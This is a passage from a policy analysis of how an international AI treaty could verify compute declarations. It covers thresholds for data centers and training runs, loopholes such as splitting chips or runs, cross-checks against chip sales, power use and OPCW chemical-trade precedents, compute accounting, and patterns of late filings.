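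An AI treaty could require companies to declare sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and open those above 100,000 to routine inspection. No existing proposal uses this pair of thresholds, but there are reasons for both. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a company that failed to declare one would run a real risk of discovery. In 29 days, a site with 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site with 100,000 can complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier example.

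Medium-sized cloud companies, the smaller sites of the largest ones, and some public research centers would fall between the two thresholds. For example, JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as the H100. Its operator would file a declaration but would not receive routine visits.

The gap between the thresholds would give officials useful warning only if sites grew gradually. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site growing at that rate would take almost two years to go from 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But xAI's Colossus 1, which set the record in August 2024, opened with about 100,000 chips and would have crossed both thresholds on its first day. Planned capacity should therefore count too, so that a company has to declare a large site while it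 is still under construction.

A site below the inspection threshold can also do a very large run if it takes longer. About 30,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which Epoch AI uses as the typical length of the largest runs. To address this, the treaty could make a site of any size inspectable while it hosts a declared run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same approach would work for models. If developers declared training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and officials examined only those above 10²⁶, about 100 existing models would be declared and about 30 of them examined. The roughly 70 models declared but not examined would include Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and the French company Mistral's Large 2.

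### Splitting chips, sites and runs

Suppose a company owns 27,000 H100s and the declaration threshold is 10,000 per site. If the company puts 9,000 in each of three buildings, or gives 9,000 to each of three subsidiaries, nobody has to file a declaration.

The remedy is to add up all the chips under common control. A corporate group with more than 10,000 chips in a country would have to declare every site there above some small minimum, perhaps 500. This would not catch three companies with separate owners that each kept 9,000 chips and lent them to one another. It would also miss a group with 9,000 chips in each of three countries, unless its home government required it to declare its chips worldwide. A group based in a country outside the treaty could avoid that requirement too.

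A company could also move chips out of a site just before the count. The draft treaty forbids owners to rotate chips among sites "to defeat monitoring", but officials would have to prove that motive. It would be simpler to ask for the largest number of chips at the site on any day of the year, just as Schedule 1 laboratories already report the largest amount of a chemical they stored.

A treaty could treat linked sites with different owners as one site if they had worked on the same training run in the past 12 months. But if each site had only 9,000 chips, none would file a return, and officials would have to rely on the list of sites in the developer's training return to learn about the links.

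Very small clusters are the hardest to deal with. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s each, with chips worth about $50 million in total, could together reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if the links between them caused no delay. The draft forbids owners to network small clusters in this way, but Scher and colleagues concede that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

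A developer can also divide a run among cloud providers. The developer would still have to declare the total, which the National Authority could check by adding up the providers' reports on their customers. That check would fail if the developer used a different shell company to rent from each provider, or if one of the providers was in a country outside the treaty.

Customers could also avoid a quarterly threshold by splitting their use across two quarters. In the earlier example, a customer return is due above 7 million H100-hours in a quarter. A customer that uses 6 million hours in March and 6 million in April stays below the threshold in both quarters, although a rolling 90-day total would show 12 million.

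If training compute were counted only within a time window, a developer could stay under the threshold by pausing until the window had passed. The total should include all the training that contributed to the current weights, regardless of when it happened or which company did it. Even this total would not cover distillation, where a new model learns from an existing model's outputs, because the new model does not start from the existing model's weights.

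### Better algorithms

None of these rules helps when developers learn to build an equally capable model with less computation. Epoch AI cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year, and Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ after 2.1 years at the threefold rate, 3.9 years at the slowest rate, and 1.4 years at the fastest.

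Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold by itself. A threshold that officials review once a year could be badly out of date by the next review.

This also makes undeclared sites harder to find. If a dangerous run needs 100,000 chips today, at the threefold rate it would need 10,000 in about two years, 1,000 in about four and 100 in about six. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Within about four years, a threshold based on a fixed level of ability could therefore fall to a size that governments cannot reliably detect. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms, which no system of declarations could do.

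Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. To keep covering only the most advanced models, it would have to rise with the compute used in the largest training runs, which Epoch AI says has grown about fivefold a year. To keep covering every model of a given ability, it would have to fall by two-thirds each year. After two years, a threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ in the first case and 1.1 × 10²⁵ in the second, a 225-fold difference.

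Erben and colleagues prefer a threshold that rises as the most advanced models use more compute. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the top 10 to 20 models, and in 2025 they advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it twice a year. If Epoch AI's projection is right, about 30 models have already passed that level.

They also consider an automatic threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, which would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would save negotiators from agreeing on a new number each time, but a company could raise the threshold for everybody by announcing an enormous run, or hold it down by keeping one secret.

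There is a good argument for tying the thresholds to ability instead, because a model that can help someone make a nerve agent is still dangerous when newer models are better at it. Erben and colleagues reply that society adapts, partly by using other AI systems for defense. This is more convincing for software attacks, where defenders can patch the flaws, than for chemical weapons.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* makes the more basic objection that small models trained on small datasets can sometimes be the most capable of their kind. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still consider training compute the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Both can be right, because the link between computation and ability is strongest in general-purpose models. The American order of 2023 had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for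 models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The EU instead lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

### Low thresholds or high ones

Scher and colleagues argue for low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a threshold that is too high could be disastrous. Low thresholds also make it harder to avoid declaration by splitting chips among small sites. To hide 100,000 chips in undeclared sites, a company would need at least 10 sites if the threshold were 10,000 chips, and at least 6,250 if it were 16.

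But 16 H100s are only two standard servers. A university department that bought a third would have to put its chips in a monitored facility, and Scher and colleagues list three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. The training threshold of 10²² FLOP is even lower in practice. By their figures, 16 H100s reach it in about a week, which would cost roughly $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. A doctoral student could spend that much on one experiment, and would first need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The draft allows exemptions from the training rules for work such as medical technology, but the servers would stay on the register.

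The EU's threshold does not burden universities in that way, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs around $14 million. All 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are companies, and according to Stanford HAI, industry now produces more than 90 percent of notable models. The dispute in Europe is mainly about smaller companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral's two models on the list took 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would exclude both.

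The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that month, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months. The EU's capacity to examine them is limited, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. About 100 models are above 10²⁵, or almost three per employee.

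This is a strong argument for a high inspection threshold but a weak one against a low declaration threshold, because officials can process a routine return without testing the model. The declaration threshold should depend on how well officials can find companies that don't file. If they cannot detect undeclared sites of 500 chips, a duty to declare them would fall mostly on honest owners. Negotiators could therefore start at 10,000 chips and move toward 1,000 as detection improves. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 similarly left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

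A revenue test like the one for New York's register would also spare universities and most start-ups. It would be a mistake in a treaty, because a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it has sold anything.

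## Cross-checking declarations against other records

A false declaration is easier to catch if someone else must report the same fact. The OPCW relies on this for trade in chemicals, because one member state's declared exports should appear in another's declared imports. None of the AI laws described so far requires officials to compare two companies' declarations, so the AI checks in this section are proposals or worked examples. Only the chemical checks are in force.

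### How the OPCW matches exports with imports

For each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, the OPCW compares the exporter's yearly figure with the importer's. If the figures differ by more than the chemical's declaration threshold (30 tonnes for Schedule 3), the OPCW records a transfer discrepancy.

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* includes a worked example with two Schedule 3 chemicals, methyldiethanolamine and triethanolamine. In it, State A declares its exports to State B, and State B declares its imports from State A.

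| Chemical | A's exports (tonnes) | B's imports (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine, as declared | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Triethanolamine, as declared | Under 30 | 32 | Not calculated |
| Methyldiethanolamine, corrected | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Triethanolamine, corrected | 31 | 32 | 1 |

State A had exported 11 tonnes of triethanolamine by its own count, so it declared "under 30". The 35-tonne gap in the first row is a discrepancy, and the OPCW asks for an explanation. State A checks its records and finds that it had listed a 20-tonne shipment under the wrong chemical. After the correction, both gaps are below 30 tonnes, and the OPCW no longer counts either as a discrepancy.

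But the correction only moved 20 tonnes from one row to another. State A still reports a total of 66 tonnes of the two chemicals, and State B reports 52. The case no longer counts as a discrepancy, but nobody has explained the 14-tonne difference.

### Seven in ten large transfers do not match

The first row of the next table comes from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the others come from the OPCW's annual reports (2024, 2025).

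| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Mismatched | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 (71%) | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 (71%) | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

The discrepancy rate has hardly changed in four years, although the OPCW writes to governments about their discrepancies every year. The annual reports give the number of discrepancies but not the tonnage involved or how many of them governments later explained.

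Most known causes of discrepancies are mundane. Clerks enter litres instead of kilograms, or read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half tonnes because their country uses a decimal comma. Exporters name a country that the cargo only passed through. A ship that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. Discrepancies can arise even when two governments agree on what was shipped. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number, and the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals match, but the comparison yields three discrepancies.

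Mismatches between countries' declarations come more often from differences between national rules than from typing errors. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) reports that, in governments' explanations of the mismatches for 2015, the most common causes were differences in how they applied the agreed rules and collected trade data. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), for example, states that Britain sets no minimum quantity for its Schedule 2 and 3 declarations. Britain's totals therefore include small shipments that a trading partner with a minimum may leave out.

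To close a case, a government fills in a reply form. It picks a cause from a list, gives the quantity affected and enters a new figure if the old one was wrong. If the cause is a shipment at the end of the year, the OPCW subtracts the quantity from both years' discrepancies, and neither government has to amend its figures. A government that finds no error can choose "not identified", which confirms its original figure. If both governments do so, the difference remains unexplained.

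Declarations match far more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving governments had reported 28 of them. For 2022 the figure was nine out of ten. It helps that these transfers are few and tiny, but the reporting method is also different. Governments report each Schedule 1 shipment separately and give notice of it in advance, whereas for the other schedules they compare yearly totals that each country has compiled under its own rules. An AI regime would do well to copy the Schedule 1 method wherever it can.

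### What a mismatch can prove

A transfer discrepancy means that at least one of the two figures is wrong or that the two governments counted differently. It is not by itself evidence of a weapons program, and it does not identify a company, because the national totals contain no names.

Frequent false alarms also make real ones harder to notice. Suppose five of the 567 mismatches for 2023 resulted from the diversion of chemicals. Officials who investigated all 567 would find an innocent explanation for more than 99 percent of them, and might start to investigate less carefully.

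Matching figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. If both governments leave out the same shipment, comparing their declarations won't reveal it. A chemical that a factory makes and uses on the same site never crosses a border, so no second government reports it. The method works best against a dishonest party whose trading partner reports honestly and carefully.

### Chips sold and chips declared

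Chipmakers' sales are the closest AI equivalent of chemical exports. If chipmakers reported sales to a registry, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, officials could compare those reports with the chips that owners declare.

Suppose a chipmaker reports selling 50,000 chips to buyers in one country in a year, and owners there declare 46,000 new ones. Of the 4,000 undeclared chips, 2,500 were still at sea on 31 December and 1,000 were in a distributor's warehouse, which leaves 500 unaccounted for. If the reports and declarations contained only totals, officials could not tell which 500 chips these were. With serial numbers, they could list the chips and ask the first buyer of each one where it went.

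Serial numbers would thus allow the item-by-item matching that works for Schedule 1 chemicals. But chipmakers often sell to firms that assemble servers in another country, so the first buyer may not be in the country where the chips end up. A high declaration threshold would also cause mismatches. If only sites with at least 10,000 chips had to file, a university's chips at a smaller site would appear in the sales records but in no declaration. Small buyers would at least have to confirm that they received their chips and report any resale.

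Baker and colleagues suggest that officials check random samples of chips, from the factory to the scrapyard, rather than every chip. If 10,000 of 15 million listed chips had disappeared, a random sample of about 4,500 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Officials would have to draw the sample from the chipmakers' list, because a hidden chip won't be on its owner's list. They would also need records of scrapped chips. If owners had thrown away 1 percent of all chips without reporting it, the sample would include about 45 of those, and a stolen chip would be hard to distinguish from them.

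*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and several small sites can work together as one large one. Inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, they could check chips' locations by measuring how quickly the chips reply to signals from several servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from somewhere else, so this method would need more secure chips or an added processor.

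Neither method covers chips sold before the records began. Baker and colleagues think officials could trace many of these chips afterward, but call existing chips a challenge.

### Provider returns and developer returns

When a developer rents chips, the developer's training return and the provider's customer return cover the same work, but their figures will rarely match exactly. In the earlier example, a developer used 100,000 H100s for 29 days in March and declared 70 million chip-hours. If it had reserved the chips for the whole month, the provider would report 74.4 million. The extra 4.4 million hours are setup and waiting time.

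Timing would cause larger gaps. If the run had started on 16 March, the provider would report about 38 million chip-hours for the first quarter and 32 million for the second, while the developer would report one run of 70 million. This is the same kind of mismatch as with the December shipment. The simplest remedy is for the National Authority to number each run before it starts and have both companies put that number on their returns. Officials could then add up the provider's figures for the run across quarters. The two companies would also need to use the same definition of a chip-hour, which could count either the time a customer reserves or the time the chips are busy.

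This comparison has the same gap as the one for trade in phosgene. A developer that trains on its own chips, as Google largely does, has no provider, so there is no second return to check against. A provider and a developer with the same owner, or under pressure from the same government, could also agree on a false figure. In these cases, officials need evidence from outside company paperwork.

### Declared capacity, power and satellite images

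Electricity is one such source. By the earlier estimate, an efficient site needs about 1.4 kW per H100, including its share of the server and cooling. A site that declares 60,000 H100s should use about 84 MW at full load. If the power company's meter shows 140 MW, the extra 56 MW could power another 40,000 chips.

High power use could also be the result of poor cooling. The servers for 60,000 H100s use 76.5 MW. If the whole site uses 1.9 times as much power as its servers, it would draw 145 MW with nothing hidden. Officials can avoid much of this uncertainty by metering the server racks rather than the building, but they would still have to check for generators or cables that bypass the meters.

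Power readings are a poor guide to the type of chip, since Nvidia's newer GB200s do almost twice as much computation as H100s with the same power. A company that declared the older chips and installed the newer ones would pass the power test, so someone has to inspect the hardware.

Satellites can photograph construction, cooling equipment and substations, and infrared cameras can detect heat. States can already use these methods without the owner's consent. But Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, because they may miss a data center that is underground, underwater or disguised as something else. Harack and colleagues similarly think such methods can reveal the broad shape of a country's investment in computing and power, but not reliably what the computers do.

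Published information can fill some of the gaps. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the IAEA does this for nuclear programs. Its software searches news reports, company announcements, scientific papers and social media, and refreshes the results twice a day. Analysts check the results for their assigned countries against government declarations and inspectors' findings. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI soon, since they wouldn't need anyone's permission, but that mandatory hardware lists for data centers are further off because no international body has the power to demand them.

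Another way to check declarations is to compare them with the records of companies that sell chips, transformers, cooling units and networking equipment to large data centers. Officials could also ask whether a company's account makes commercial sense. As an example of a questionable account, Baker and colleagues describe a leading AI developer that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

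### A balance for one site

None of these comparisons would reveal an undeclared training run at a properly declared data center. To detect one, officials would have to account for how the chips' time was used, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting.

Take a site with 100,000 H100s over a quarter of 90 days:

100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours

If a company reports everything its chips did, including experiments and idle time, officials have to decide how much it could have exaggerated each figure.

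| Use | Declared (million chip-hours) | Least it could have taken | Possible exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| Answering users | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| Experiments and tests | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Idle or under repair | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Not explained | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 216 | 176 | 40 |

The training figure follows from a formula in Baker and colleagues' report. Officials first confirm the size of the run in FLOP. They then assume that the developer worked efficiently, and calculate the time it needed:

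chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour at its rated speed. The developer says it achieved 40 percent of this, but Baker and colleagues report that about 50 percent is already common in training. At 50 percent, the run would have taken 56 million chip-hours instead of 70 million, and a dishonest developer could have used the other 14 million for something else.

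The margins for the other uses (10 percent for answering users, 20 percent for experiments and about 6 percent for idle time) are assumptions and may be optimistic. Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the work, the hardware and the software, so officials will have more trouble estimating it for a mixture of small jobs than for one large run.

In the worst case, then, 40 million chip-hours could go undetected in this balance, or 19 percent of the total. At 50 percent utilization, they would be enough for a training run of 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the EU's threshold and 18 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Even if all the other figures were exact, the 10 million unexplained hours alone would be enough for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

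Honest errors would partly cancel out. If the four margins were independent, they would usually add up to about 18 million chip-hours rather than 30 million. Officials can't rely on this, because a company that wanted to hide a run would skew every figure in the same direction.

A margin of 40 million hours would be acceptable if the limit on undeclared runs were 10²⁶ FLOP, which corresponds to 56 million hours, or 26 percent of the quarter. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin could be at most 5.6 million hours, or 2.6 percent, and even careful measurement might not achieve that. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. At this site, 1 percent of a quarter's computing is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1.

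Officials would also have to add up unexplained chip-hours over many months and across all of a company's sites. If 40 million chip-hours were unexplained at one site every quarter, a hidden run there would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after about 126 days, even though each quarter's balance looked acceptable. Ten such sites could reach that total in under two weeks if splitting the run between them didn't slow it down.

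Strict assumptions disadvantage honest firms. A developer that really did run at 40 percent would have 14 million chip-hours that the officials' formula doesn't account for. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers become more efficient, possibly with compensation. They acknowledge that this would mean transferring technology, which a rival government may not want to do.

Officials could also use the chips' electricity consumption to estimate how many operations they performed, and compare the estimate with the declared total. For training, the repeated calculations described earlier complicate this comparison. Officials could cap how much repetition they accept, but a strict cap would make training considerably less efficient. Chips answering users' questions normally don't repeat calculations, so the method suits that part of the balance better.

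### Proving what the chips did

The balance is only as reliable as the evidence for each declared use. For a training run, the developer would keep its code, data and regular checkpoints. Officials could then rerun randomly chosen parts of the run on computers that both sides trust and check whether they got nearly the same weights.

If the developer saved a checkpoint every hour, the 29-day run would consist of about 700 stretches. If a tenth of them were false, a random sample of 23 would have about a 91 percent chance of including a false one. Repeating those 23 would take 2.3 million chip-hours, about 3 percent of the original run, or more than three months on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. To finish sooner, officials would need a larger cluster or shorter stretches. Researchers also still have to rule out records that a developer has constructed to pass the test without doing the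 work.

Successfully repeating a declared run proves that it took place, but not how long it took or what else the chips were doing, so officials would still need the balance.

Answers to users are harder to check because officials would need to see some of the users' questions. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost 0.01 percent or less of what it costs to produce the answers. The difficulty is confidentiality, since many customers don't want a provider to keep their questions and some AI companies promise not to. Companies could keep a small random sample for a few days, or large customers could store their own records and produce them on request.

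Unlike a large training run, answering text questions needs very little communication between groups of about 128 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes dividing chips into such groups and limiting the speed of the connections between them. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. In the example, the chips answering users could not have taken part in a large run, so their 9-million-hour margin would be removed and the most that could be hidden would fall from 40 million chip-hours to 31 million. One isolated group could still perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a quarter. The limits would also hamper services that produce images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could make them ineffective.

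### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues argue that states shouldn't depend on any one of these methods, and they group the methods into six layers. Each layer would, on its own, confirm that declarations are accurate and that declared work follows the rules, look for undeclared work at known sites, and look for hidden sites. A violator would then have to defeat all six layers.

| Layer | Evidence | What exists | What is missing |
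|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data a chip used | Early versions in some chips | Chips that can resist a government's attempts to tamper with them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Taps that cover part of the traffic | Redesigned equipment to cover all of it |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Electricity meters | Finer sensors, trusted clusters and reliable analysis |
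| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Many programs in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a determined state |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Ordinary interviewing | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Existing agencies | Proof that other countries can check |

Security features in the chips would give the most precise evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a confidential safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. But these features were built to resist ordinary commercial threats, and researchers with small budgets have broken comparable ones. Their faults often can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

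Network taps and sensors can be added to chips already in use, which makes them cheaper to introduce. The most accurate version would need a device for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack of servers would be far easier to install, but the accounting would be less precise. The inspecting state would also need assurance that nobody has tampered with the readings, and the host that the devices aren't a means of spying. The proposed solution is a simple design that both sides can examine, with some devices taken apart at random.

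The November 2024 estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* give a rough idea of the order in which methods could become available.

| Method | Estimated time to develop |
|---|---|
| Company records of what every chip did | Under a year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under a year |
| Recognizing approved work by its pattern of power use | Under two years |
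| Repeating parts of declared runs | One to five years |
| Tamper-proof monitoring processors beside the chips | Two to five years |

The pattern method needs some cooperation at the start. An inspector would read the code for an approved job once and record how the chips' power use rises and falls while they run it. If later readings matched that record, the inspector would not need to see the code again. Without the initial inspection, the method would be weak, because a government could slightly slow a training run to make it resemble other work.

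More access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read a company's code don't need special chips to learn what the code does. States that trusted each other enough to grant such access could therefore start verification earlier, but the states that most need verification are the least likely to allow that access.

### Employees and intelligence agencies

The last three layers depend on people, and a government could set them up fastest. Large AI projects employ many people who might notice a false declaration if they were allowed to see the relevant part of it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, without counting most of the staff who built and maintained the data centers. A treaty could require companies to send many employees to brief private meetings with inspectors,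 so that attending one would not mark anyone as an informant.

A government could respond by restricting a secret project to a small, closely watched group. That becomes easier as AI systems do more of the programming and research, since fewer people need to know about it.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But other governments may be unable to check this evidence, and an agency may refuse to reveal how it was obtained. Few countries would be persuaded by one great power's accusation against another without evidence they could examine themselves.

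### When the figures still disagree

When records don't match, officials should first ask for an explanation. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal with ambiguous findings, like those under some arms control treaties. If the answer is unsatisfactory, officials could take larger samples at the site, then ask for access they would not normally have. In an extreme case, they could demand that the company switch off some of its chips during the investigation, which would be very costly if the suspicion proved wrong.

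Inspection is the final check in the chemical regime too. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. It recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 of the 200, inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Three sites turned out not to be inspectable because of errors in their declarations. Most of these errors would have been hard to find by comparing documents, particularly for sites making unscheduled chemicals, since there are no trade figures for those chemicals to compare with the declarations.

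At a data center, inspectors could read serial numbers, check the meters and look for equipment missing from the declaration. The chips keep no trace of past work, so inspectors would also need the company's records and saved copies of its models. A treaty would therefore have to require companies to keep these until officials had finished reconciling the accounts for the period they cover.

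## Late, incomplete and missing declarations

Officials can compare two declarations only once both have arrived, and some governments miss the OPCW's deadline every spring. The OPCW has figures on missed deadlines going back to 1997. No international AI regime has such a record, but the OPCW's gives a fair idea of what to expect.

### How many governments file on time

OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) counts 69 governments that had something to declare for 2024 and filed by the 31 March 2025 deadline. The percentage that filed on time depends on the cutoff date for counting late declarations, because each late filer adds to the total.

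| Activities in | Date of the count | Filed on time | Filed in total | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31 May 2024 | 68 | 83 | 82% |
| 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 68 | 88 | 77% |
| 2024 | 31 May 2025 | 69 | 83 | 83% |
| 2024 | 31 March 2026 | 69 | 90 | 77% |
| 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 66 | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Each late return adds to the total filed but not to the number filed on time, so the on-time share can only fall. The total leaves out any government that owes a return but never files it.

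Of the 21 states that filed late returns for 2024, Belgium, Iraq and Latvia were one day late, and seven others were no more than 30 days late. Turkmenistan filed in November. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, 364 days late, by which time its return for 2025 was also due.

For 2025, 24 of the 90 governments that had declared activities for 2024 had not filed by the deadline. Some may have had nothing to declare. If all 24 had activities to declare, the share on time would be 73 percent. Of the 21 governments that filed late for 2024, 14 had again not filed by the deadline. Iran had not filed by then either, although it had filed 26 days early the year before.

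The OPCW also defines "on time" generously, treating a whole declaration as on time if the government files one part of it before the deadline. A government could send its Schedule 1 figures in March and everything else in November and still be counted as on time. Uzbekistan's declaration for 2024 counts as on time too, although the OPCW dates it to 5 December 2024, 26 days before the end of the year it covers.

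### When a government sends nothing

Some governments send a nil return, a statement that they have nothing to declare, though the treaty does not require one. Eleven governments sent one for 2024, and 92 of the 193 members sent nothing. Most of those 92 probably have no declarable industry, but the OPCW cannot tell that from the lack of a declaration.

In spring 2025 the OPCW contacted eight governments that had declared activities for 2023 but nothing for 2024. Comparing years this way can identify governments that stop filing, but not a country whose first declarable plant has just opened.

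The number of British organizations declaring Schedule 3 production fell from 14 in 1998 to none in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Britain marked that part of its declaration as nil, so the OPCW could tell that officials had not simply forgotten to fill it in.

A few countries have been years late with the initial declaration. OPCW's *Status Report on Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2015) lists three: Somalia filed after a year and a half, Kiribati's declaration had been due since November 2000, and Tonga's since July 2003. By the end of 2024 only Tonga's was outstanding. The OPCW cannot verify anything in Tonga without a declaration, although a small island country is unlikely to produce nerve agents.

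### What the 2007 decision changed

In November 2007 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on late declarations. It asked all members to file on time and set a deadline of 30 March 2008 for those that had never filed the annual declarations they owed. Governments that expected to be late were to say so in advance and explain why. The OPCW's staff were to publicize the requirements, and the Council has since received regular reports on which members file late.

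The next table gives the number of governments that were late each year, as of the following 31 December.

| Activities in | Average number late | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2002 | 28 | 20 to 36 |
| 2003 to 2012 | 39 | 26 to 48 |
| 2013 to 2018 | 16 | 8 to 22 |
| 2019 to 2024 | 20 | 15 to 28 |

The number of late returns did not fall soon after the decision. The OPCW reported a significant improvement in 2008, measured at the end of May, but its year-end counts show an average of 39 late returns for 2008 to 2012, compared with 36 for 2002 to 2006. For each year from 2007 to 2012, between 19 and 24 governments were more than 30 days late. That number fell to 11 for 2013 and one for 2014, although a few more returns for 2014 came in after that count.

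Persistent follow-up better explains the later improvement. From early 2010, OPCW staff met representatives of governments that had been more than 30 days late at least twice. At the end of 2014 there were 13 such governments. The following spring, seven of them filed on time and two others were less than 30 days late. The meetings may not account for all of this improvement, because the OPCW also had a new electronic filing system, which 15 governments used to file on time that spring. The best year was 2018, with eight late returns. The next year's returns were due at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 28 were late.

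Governments have largely ignored the request to give advance warning. Four of the 13 that were late with their declarations for 2014 had warned the OPCW. Only one of the 21 that were late for 2024, Denmark, had done so. Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore gave warning for 2025.

### Why returns are late or missing

The OPCW's 2015 report lists five reasons governments have given: problems with passing the necessary laws, identifying declarable activities, collecting data, preparing the declaration and delivering it to The Hague. Three of the four governments that explained their late declarations that spring blamed delivery.

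A government without an implementing law may be unable to make companies report. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) found that 130 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures, 36 had partial laws, and 27 had passed none or not reported any. Only nine of those 27 answered the OPCW's request for an update. Even governments that answer can lose track of their own laws. Some reported less legislation than in earlier years and corrected their answers when the OPCW asked, and several complained of staff turnover and poor record-keeping.

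The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) lists countries whose laws were incomplete in 2021. Seven of the 21 governments that were late for 2024 are on the list (33 percent), compared with eight of the 69 that were on time (12 percent). Incomplete laws therefore seem to contribute to lateness, but two-thirds of the late governments had complete laws, including Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore.

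Companies may also not know that they must report. Britain's National Authority therefore contacts about 350 organizations a year. In 2025, 253 organizations reported amounts of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals too small for a site declaration, while only nine filed for Schedule 2 sites. A government that waits for companies to come forward will probably miss many of the small ones, and its own declaration can then be on time but incomplete.

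### Incomplete declarations

The American compliance report gives examples of incomplete declarations. Burma joined the CWC in August 2015 and filed its initial declaration a month later. According to the U.S. Department of State, the declaration omitted three urea fertilizer plants and a methanol plant, all under Burma's energy ministry and all probably above the declaration threshold. Burma had little excuse for not knowing the rules, because the OPCW had held a three-day workshop there in 2013 and the United States had offered help in January 2015. In July 2025 Burma filed a declaration for plants of this type, almost four months late.

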